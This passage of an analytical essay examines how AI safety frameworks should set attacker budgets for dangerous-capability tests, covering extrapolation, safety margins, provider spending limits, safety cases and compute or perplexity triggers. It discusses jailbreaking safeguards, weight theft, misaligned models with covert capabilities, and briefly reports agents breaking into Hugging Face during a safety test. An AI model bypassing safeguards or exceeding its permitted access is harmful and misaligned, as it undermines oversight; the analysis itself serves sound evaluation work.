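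Requiring two successes also leaves out some tasks that an attacker could use the model to complete. If a model has a 5% chance of completing a task in each run, it has only about a 2% chance of succeeding at least twice in five runs, so the task will probably not count towards its reach. But an attacker who can afford 60 independent runs has a 95% chance of at least one success. A tester can therefore use a minimum informative budget to decide how long each run should be, but not to estimate how many runs an attacker might buy.

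AISI is also developing methods to forecast high-budget performance from cheaper runs, but says it is an open question whether this is possible. The most convincing check would be to forecast the results of some expensive runs before doing them. A company could spend $5,000 on 500 runs at $10 each, use them to predict the success rate at $1,000 per run, and then spend $50,000 on 50 runs at that budget. If the method failed over this hundredfold increase, the company would have no good reason to trust it over a millionfold increase.

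### Time that money can't buy

Nobody could spend $10 million on one continuous run of an ordinary agent. The longest MirrorCode run described earlier cost about $140 a day, and the run that recreated gotree cost the equivalent of about $430 a day. At those rates, a $10 million run would last between 64 and 200 years.

An attacker with a 30-day deadline would have to divide the money among roughly 800 to 2,400 parallel runs, each costing between $4,100 and $12,900. A company could try 100 month-long runs against one target for between $400,000 and $1.3 million. It would then have to project only from 100 attempts to a few thousand at most, instead of over six orders of magnitude.

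That works reasonably well if some of the 100 runs succeed. If they all fail, the model might still have a 3% chance of success per run, which would make at least one success almost certain over 800 independent runs. The arithmetic also holds only if the agents don't cooperate. A scaffold that let 1,000 agents share their discoveries might do much better than 1,000 separate runs, and the company would have to test it at close to full size.

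The company couldn't shorten those month-long runs by spending more. Some behaviour may appear only in runs of that length, and parallel two-hour runs can't reproduce it. An agent that works for weeks has time to gain access to many machines and recover from mistakes, but also to lose track of its goal.

Release schedules leave little time for such tests. OpenAI took 25 days to decide that Astra had reached the Critical level, and Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro three months after Gemini 3 Pro. A test that simulated a six-month campaign against one target would finish after the next model was released. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers now get far less time with new models than they used to, while the cost of compute has risen sharply.

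*On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova) proposes a way to estimate the resulting delay. It uses trends in AI ability and evaluation costs to simulate tests with limited resources, then calculates how long after a model crosses a threshold evaluators would notice. A company could shorten the delay by starting long runs on an unfinished version of the model, or by continuing them after release and restricting the model if one succeeds. Starting early also has risks, as OpenAI discovered when its agents broke into Hugging Face during a safety test.

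### Can evaluators match a state's experts?

Barnett and Thiergart, two researchers at MIRI, argue that an evaluation can rule out misuse only if the evaluators are better than the attackers at finding dangerous uses. They think evaluators can probably outperform amateurs but might not match a state, which has its own specialists. Evaluators can't easily find out how far behind they are, because the full extent of a state's abilities is classified.

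Evaluators can test versions of a model that don't refuse requests, and they can fine-tune the model for a dangerous task. This gives them an advantage over ordinary customers, who may not be able to do either. But a state that steals the weights can do both, and Barnett and Thiergart cite experts who believe that determined states could steal them.

Barnett and Thiergart also give a reason not to exaggerate the threat. A state with excellent hackers may find it easier to use them than to spend months getting similar work out of a mediocre model. That becomes less true once the model can do something the hackers can't, or do their work at a much larger scale.

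They conclude that evaluations can never establish an upper limit on what a model can do, which is right if the claim covers every possible technique and budget. But a company worried about a novice with $10,000 only needs good evidence that a novice would fail, and a skilled team's failure on the same budget can provide it. No comparable team exists for testing what a state could do, at least outside governments. An institute such as AISI might be able to get help from its own country's specialists, although it probably couldn't publish much of what it learned.

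### Test, project or assume

The table gives the cost of 100 tasks with five runs each, and the best evidence that a well-funded company could realistically obtain.

| Budget per run | Cost of the test | Best available evidence |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $5,000 | Direct test |
| $1,000 | $500,000 | Direct test |
| $10,000 | $5 million | Direct test of some tasks, projection for the rest |
| $100,000 | $50 million | Projection from runs at $1,000 and $10,000 |
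| $10 million | $5 billion | Assumption |

A large AI company has little excuse for not testing directly at budgets up to about $1,000 a run, if the runs fit into the time before release. That range includes what many criminals and most amateurs could spend.

Projecting from runs at $1,000 to runs at $100,000 means extrapolating by a factor of 100. Jones and colleagues' forecasts were usually within a factor of ten over that range, but long agent runs may be harder to predict than answers to short requests. A company could reduce the uncertainty with a few runs at the full $100,000 on the most important targets.

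At $10 million, a company can still learn something from many month-long runs. If any run succeeds, a state could probably succeed too. If every run fails, any claim that a state would also fail depends on assumptions about how the curve continues and how good the state's experts are.

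## Can a framework protect people without naming a budget?

A framework that names no budget can still protect people if the company applies safeguards early enough or keeps enough control over how customers use the model. Neither fully replaces a budget, because the company can't judge how early is early enough without some idea of what an attacker would spend, and it loses control over use once somebody steals the weights or the company publishes them.

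### Acting before there is proof

The simplest defence of today's thresholds is that companies don't wait for a model to cross them. In December 2025 OpenAI was assuming that new models could pose a High risk, according to Coulton's *OpenAI* (2025), a short Bloomberg notice. In August 2026 it applied its strictest research controls to Astra because the model "may" have reached the Critical level, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

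Anthropic has done something similar in biology. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Says It Blocked AI Misuse After Its Whistleblower's Safety Warning*, the company was confident that its 2025 models were well short of being able to help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. It can't give the same assurance for its current models, so it has put stronger safeguards on them.

Once a model has the safeguards, it doesn't matter what budget would have triggered them. In some areas, companies may have reached that point permanently. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's weapons thresholds, records that Mythos Preview has probably crossed the first one. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the policy as calling for the matching protections on essentially all of the company's future models. A stated budget would add little to a threshold that every new model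 has already passed. It would still matter for the next threshold, which calls for protections the models don't yet have.

Applying safeguards early also has drawbacks. OpenAI's tighter research controls caused significant costs and delays, and its expanded monitoring requires extra compute equal to an estimated 20% of the inference compute being monitored, according to Help Net Security. Anthropic's newer safeguards restrict a wide range of biology questions that have legitimate uses. Its systems blocked a request for help with a grant application about making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic said such work could lead to better vaccines but could also make the virus more dangerous.

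A company can therefore introduce a filter or a monitor very early. If it halted training equally early, it would do so long before most people thought it necessary, and it would have a strong incentive to narrow the margin.

### How wide must the margin be?

A company that uses a safety margin treats a model as having crossed a threshold once its score reaches a set level below that threshold. If the success rate is still rising when the test ends, the size of the margin needed depends on how much more an attacker can spend than the company spent on the test.

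Take the invented model from earlier, which breaks into 17% of practice servers at $100 each and gains 12 percentage points with every tenfold increase in spending. The threshold is half of the servers, and the company tests only at $100. The score at which it should act is then

alarm score = 50 − 12 × log₁₀(*B* / 100)

where *B* is what the attacker can spend per server. The table gives the result for several attackers, along with the result if the gain were 16 points instead of 12.

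| Attacker's budget per server | Alarm score, 12 points per tenfold | Alarm score, 16 points per tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 38% | 34% |
| $10,000 | 26% | 18% |
| $100,000 | 14% | 2% |
| $10 million | None | None |

In the last row, no score is low enough to show that a model is below the threshold. Even a model that failed on every server at $100 could be past the threshold at $10 million, so the company would have to treat every model as dangerous or run a larger test.

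To choose between 26% and 14%, the company has to decide which attacker it is worried about. So it needs a budget to set the margin, whether or not it publishes that budget. It also needs to know the slope of the curve. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens, so a margin based on the last generation may be too narrow for the next.

A company can learn more from a cheap test by including easier tasks. At $100, two models might both fail to break into any well-defended servers, while the stronger one breaks into a third of the badly defended servers and the weaker one breaks into none. The company could base its alarm on the easier servers, but it would need evidence from earlier models of how success on easy servers relates to success on hard ones, including at larger budgets.

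### What can a novice spend?

Some thresholds name an actor, and defenders of the current wording can say that this already implies a budget. A novice with an undergraduate science degree doesn't have $10 million, so a sensible reader of the threshold will test with a budget closer to what an ordinary person can afford.

Naming the actor rules out the most extreme budgets, but two sensible evaluators could still choose very different ones. Suppose a cyber threshold concerns novices. One evaluator imagines a student who pays $20 a month for three months, and another imagines a few friends with $50,000 in savings. All of them are novices, but the friends can spend over 800 times as much as the student. If each spends everything on one server, the invented model succeeds 14% of the time for the student and 49% for the friends. The first evaluator would report that the model was far below the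 threshold, and the second that it had almost reached it.

The disagreement may be smaller in biology, where a novice may gain little from extra inference. But the friends could spend the difference on a laboratory, and it isn't clear from the word "novice" whether the evaluator should count that.

In cybersecurity, the link between an attacker's skill and the danger they pose is also weakening. In its September report on misuse, Anthropic said that elaborate attacks no longer require sophisticated skills, and that lone individuals can create threats that would have been impossible a year earlier. If a good scaffold supplies the skill, novices differ mostly in how much money and time they have.

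Vague standards can work if people apply them consistently. Courts use "reasonable care" without defining it numerically, and lawyers can predict many of the results because judges publish their decisions and follow earlier ones. AI companies have no shared record of this kind, so an evaluator at one company doesn't normally see how an evaluator at another interpreted "novice".

Companies that sell access to models have some evidence about real attackers. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted in seven areas, including hacking, fraud and biological misuse. The actors included spyware vendors, politically motivated individuals and state-sponsored groups. A provider can usually see how many tokens each account used, so it could publish typical spending for each kind of actor. That would give evaluators a common starting point,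 although it would cover only the attackers who were caught, and only what they spent with that provider.

### Limits that the provider sets

A company that runs its own model can limit an attacker's budget as well as estimate it. Suppose a provider lets new customers spend $1,000 a month and checks their identity before raising the limit. An attacker who wanted to spend $100,000 in a month without a check would need 100 accounts, and the provider could look for groups of accounts that seemed to be working on the same thing. If the provider were confident of catching anyone with more than ten accounts, it would only need to test the model with a budget of about $10,000.

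This is a good argument, and probably the best reason not to worry about very large budgets for a model that customers can reach only through the company's service. But the company still has to name a budget, because the spending limit is one and the model's safety depends on it. If the sales team later raises the limit to $50,000, the company has to test again at the higher figure, so the framework should record the limit used in the original test.

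The controls also have to work. Only one case of misuse in Anthropic's September report involved its most powerful Fable and Mythos-class models. It was a campaign to copy a model's capabilities into another model without permission, which Anthropic called covert and "industrial-scale". A spending limit should make an operation of that size difficult. A successful copy would also be outside Anthropic's control, so the people who made it could run it without any limit.

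Controls can also lapse through ordinary mistakes. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters for biological weapons did not run on its contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. Contractors were presumably less likely than anonymous customers to misuse the model, but Anthropic was relying on a safeguard that was missing from part of its traffic. A provider that relies on spending limits would need to check regularly that they apply to every way of accessing the model.

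A provider can also test again after release. If a new scaffold makes a model more dangerous, the provider can tighten the filters or withdraw the model. Under version 3 of its policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and updates its analysis when it releases a significant new model. Mowshowitz points out that six months is a long time when new models appear about every two months. Retesting still helps, because the company doesn't have to predict every future scaffold at release.

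None of this works for weights that anyone can download. The developer can't see or cap how much people spend, and can't recall the model when a better scaffold appears. Mowshowitz thinks open-weight models probably can't meet the standard Anthropic recommends to the industry for known chemical and biological weapons, which involves monitoring use of the model and preventing theft of the weights. The developer of an open-weight model has to consider the largest budget any relevant attacker might have, with scaffolds that don't yet exist.

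Theft of the weights removes the provider's controls too, so a framework that relies on those controls also relies on the company's security. A state with $10 million to spend on one task is the kind of attacker most likely to be able to steal the weights.

### Written arguments in place of thresholds

Companies have begun to abandon pass-or-fail thresholds. In January 2025, Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* explained why they might have to. Companies had justified releases by showing that their models couldn't do dangerous things. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research predicted that such arguments would fail within a year. Lawrence Chan of METR expected that once models could do dangerous things, companies would have to show instead that safeguards and close monitoring prevented the harm.

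The usual form for the new kind of argument is the safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace to safety-critical industries. These include aviation and nuclear power. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four parts:

- **Objectives:** what has to be true for the system to be safe enough.
- **Arguments:** why the system meets those objectives.
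- **Evidence:** why a reader should believe the arguments.
- **Scope:** the conditions under which the case holds.

Anthropic's risk reports have much of this structure. The argument about misaligned models in its August *Risk Report* (2026) consists of eight main claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and a later one is that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from certain kinds of misalignment.

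OpenAI has not gone as far. Its 2025 *Updating our Preparedness Framework* introduced Safeguards Reports, which explain how its protections work and how it has checked them. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any frontier training run with reinforcement learning continues. OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and said it was still writing the framework for them. Its guidelines covered only this kind of training, not deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

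By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required one safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and another before public release. At each stage it considers whether the protections together are enough for the model's capabilities and access.

### How much effort must the safeguards withstand?

A safety case that argues a model is incapable still leaves the budget question open. *Safety cases for frontier AI* notes that companies could base safety cases for current systems on the same capability evaluations that their frameworks already use. Turning a model's failure at $100 per task into a structured argument doesn't make the model safer. Anthropic's August report acknowledges, as a limitation of its case, that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes.

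If the case relies instead on safeguards, the question is how much effort they must withstand. Attackers can keep trying to get around a filter, and one that survives a week of attempts may not survive a year. Even in its first risk report, in February, Anthropic considered how available "universal jailbreaks" were, meaning methods that get a model to answer many different kinds of forbidden request.

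If a model runs on the company's own servers, an attacker has to pay both to get past the safeguards and to run the model. Suppose a dangerous job takes $5,000 of inference, and getting past the safeguards takes $60,000 of skilled work. The safeguards put the job out of reach for somebody with $10,000, but not for a group with $100,000. If the group steals the weights, or somebody else shares a working method for free, most of the $60,000 cost disappears.

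Repeated attempts to get around a model's safeguards leave traces with its provider, while breaking into a private practice copy of a server does not. The provider can block the accounts and fix the weakness, so an attacker who spends ten times as much may gain less than the same increase would bring in a capability test.

Anthropic has some evidence of how results change with effort. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* says the company had tested its safeguards partly with a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses. Anthropic worried that future attackers might be more sophisticated than these methods could simulate, and aimed to build an internal system at least as good as the bounty's hundreds of participants combined.

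In October 2026 Anthropic reported that an automated system had beaten the best human bounty submissions in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other. The comparisons covered eight questions on each of three generations of Anthropic's filters for biological weapons. The system needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks to months.

This makes large tests of safeguards quicker, and so more likely to happen before a release. It also makes surviving a bounty weaker evidence than it seemed, because an attacker with a similar system could do better than the bounty's participants did. But beating those participants doesn't show that the system can match a state attacker. The hours also don't specify a budget, because an automated system can run many attempts in parallel and use a great deal of compute in a day.

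The missing figure fits naturally in a safety case's statement of scope. A company could write that its argument holds against groups who spend up to $100,000 on both steps and does not cover theft of the weights. Readers would then know which attackers the argument leaves out.

### Who decides whether the argument is good enough?

Critics' main complaint about this approach is that a company can always write an argument that convinces itself. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy replaced its fixed safety levels with a requirement for analysis that makes a strong case for safety. Mowshowitz argues that the levels were valuable to outsiders because they obliged Anthropic to keep its promises, even when that proved expensive, or admit that it had broken them. Now Anthropic decides what counts as a strong argument, can change the policy at any time, and has no fixed test that a model must pass before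 release. He concludes that the policy is a plan and that outsiders have to trust the company.

The earlier promise was firmer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless the company has measures to keep the risk acceptable. Nathan Calvin of Encode has criticised Anthropic for abandoning unilateral commitments to slow down or stop, as Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

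Anthropic's leaders dispute that the company has no restraints. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, answered Calvin by listing costly decisions, including delaying Mythos and filtering biology requests very aggressively. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, thinks the new version still pushes the company to reduce risks and helps people agree on what the risks are. Anthropic said it intended the changes to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

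Amodei's list is evidence that the company will sometimes make large sacrifices for safety. But it doesn't let anyone know in advance how the company will respond to a particular test result, which is the purpose of a threshold.

Karnofsky has a point about transparency. The August risk report revealed the eleven months without biological filters, which a statement that the model had passed or failed would not have done. Critics can examine written arguments, including the assumptions about attackers if the company states them.

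Frameworks work much better when someone independent has the job of examining them. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not requested an external review of the August report. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations that the company's leaders can reject, although a board committee oversees their decisions.

A number in the policy wouldn't have solved this problem alone. Anthropic had figures in its 2023 policy and removed them in a later version. But that change was public, so anyone could criticise it. A company that has promised only a strong argument can lower its standard from one report to the next without changing its policy.

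### Training compute as the trigger

A framework could avoid inference budgets by tying safeguards to training compute. The developer knows roughly how much compute a model will take before training starts, and a weak test can't change the figure. Companies have used training compute to decide when to test. OpenAI's 2023 draft framework required evaluations at least every time effective training compute doubled, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Effective compute accounts for better algorithms as well as more computation. Anthropic had similar checkpoints, but Mowshowitz notes that version 3 of its framework dropped them.

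MIRI's Technical Governance Team wants governments to go much further. It has proposed an international agreement that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval above 10^22. These limits would achieve little if people could make up for any shortage of training by running a model for longer. In August 2026, MIRI published an analysis of that problem by Fernando Ruiloba Portilla, a fellow with the team. The analysis doesn't necessarily represent MIRI's view.

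Ruiloba Portilla collected public results on four benchmarks: advanced science questions (GPQA-Diamond), competition mathematics, Humanity's Last Exam, and reasoning over long documents. He grouped the runs by how many tokens they used and averaged the ten best scores in each group. For models released in each half-year, these averages levelled off as token use increased, but newer models scored higher with the same number of tokens.

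He then compared how many tokens models trained with different amounts of compute needed to score 70% on GPQA-Diamond. Models trained with about 10^25 operations needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with a tenth as many operations needed 1.6 million. He gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which is the source of MIRI's factor of 25, but the two token counts differ by a factor of about 14, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. Either figure fits an earlier estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson, who put the increase at one to two orders of magnitude.

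At 1.4 to 1, a user with 10,000 times the usual inference could make up for about 700 times less training, which is close to the 1,000 times in Ord's 2025 example. The analysis therefore roughly agrees with Ord on the rate of exchange, but it suggests that extra inference stops making up for less training well before 10,000 times the usual amount, because the curves level off.

The rate also varies with the task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two OpenAI models released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger model was trained with nine times as much compute. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, its score rose about five times as fast with extra tokens as the smaller model's. On another benchmark, tau2-bench, the smaller model gained more. Each rate comes from just two reasoning settings, so the exact ratios are unreliable, but a limit based on one benchmark could still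 be wrong for another.

A compute limit therefore needs an allowance for inference. A regulator who thought attackers might use 25 times the usual amount of inference compute would have to set the limit about ten times lower. The regulator would still be choosing an inference budget, although one allowance could cover every model.

### Why MIRI found plateaus and AISI found rising curves

MIRI's plateaus are compatible with AISI's cyber tests, in which success was still rising at 50 million tokens, mainly because the two results cover very different amounts of inference. MIRI's token counts are totals for a whole benchmark. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, so 1.6 million tokens is about 8,000 per question if the model answers each one once. AISI allowed over 6,000 times as many for a single attempt at a task.

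The tasks differ too. Three of MIRI's four benchmarks consist of self-contained exam questions, which don't give a model the feedback it would get from attacking a server. Exam scores also have to flatten as models approach full marks.

MIRI's method could produce a plateau even if no single model has one, because its curves join averages from different models at different budgets. The runs that used the most tokens may have come from less efficient models. AISI, by contrast, followed each model through the same long runs. Ruiloba Portilla also notes that his analysis leaves out repeated attempts.

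MIRI's results are therefore reasonable evidence that extra reasoning has limits on exam questions, but they provide little evidence of what a hacking agent could do with $10,000. AISI's curves are the better guide for a cyber threshold.

### Measuring how well a model predicts text

OpenAI has recently suggested another trigger that requires no inference budget. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that companies compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. The figure that OpenAI reports is the logarithm of perplexity:

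log-perplexity = average of −log(*p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model assigned to each token that actually came next. A lower figure means better predictions. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of about 37%, and 0.8 to about 45%.

According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI saw transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerge below 0.8. Pachocki wants companies to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they won't pass until they can better monitor their models. Anews's *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, endorsed such industry-wide limits on November 30.

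Perplexity has an advantage over training compute, because it also falls when a developer finds a more efficient way to train. Ajeya Cotra of METR called it a natural metric to track and create limits around. But a perplexity limit would be hard to enforce. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief doesn't consider different companies' scores directly comparable, and that Pachocki set no first limit or date. OpenAI calculates its figures with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

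The score is also a poor guide to any particular danger. Pachocki says that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which score, and that OpenAI may not be testing for the ones that will appear next. A limit at 0.7, for example, might take effect well before or well after a model becomes able to carry out a major cyberattack.

Perplexity doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Pachocki acknowledges this weakness, which is the most serious one for the problem of budgets. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores on OpenAI's graph, although almost three years separate them. A change in how the models split text into tokens may have distorted the comparison. If the comparison is roughly right, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages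 of training and from reasoning.

GPT-5.2 can make far better use of a large inference budget than GPT-4, but a limit based on perplexity would have treated the two as about equally dangerous. Like training compute, perplexity could help a company decide when to test a model, but the company would still have to choose how much to spend on the test.
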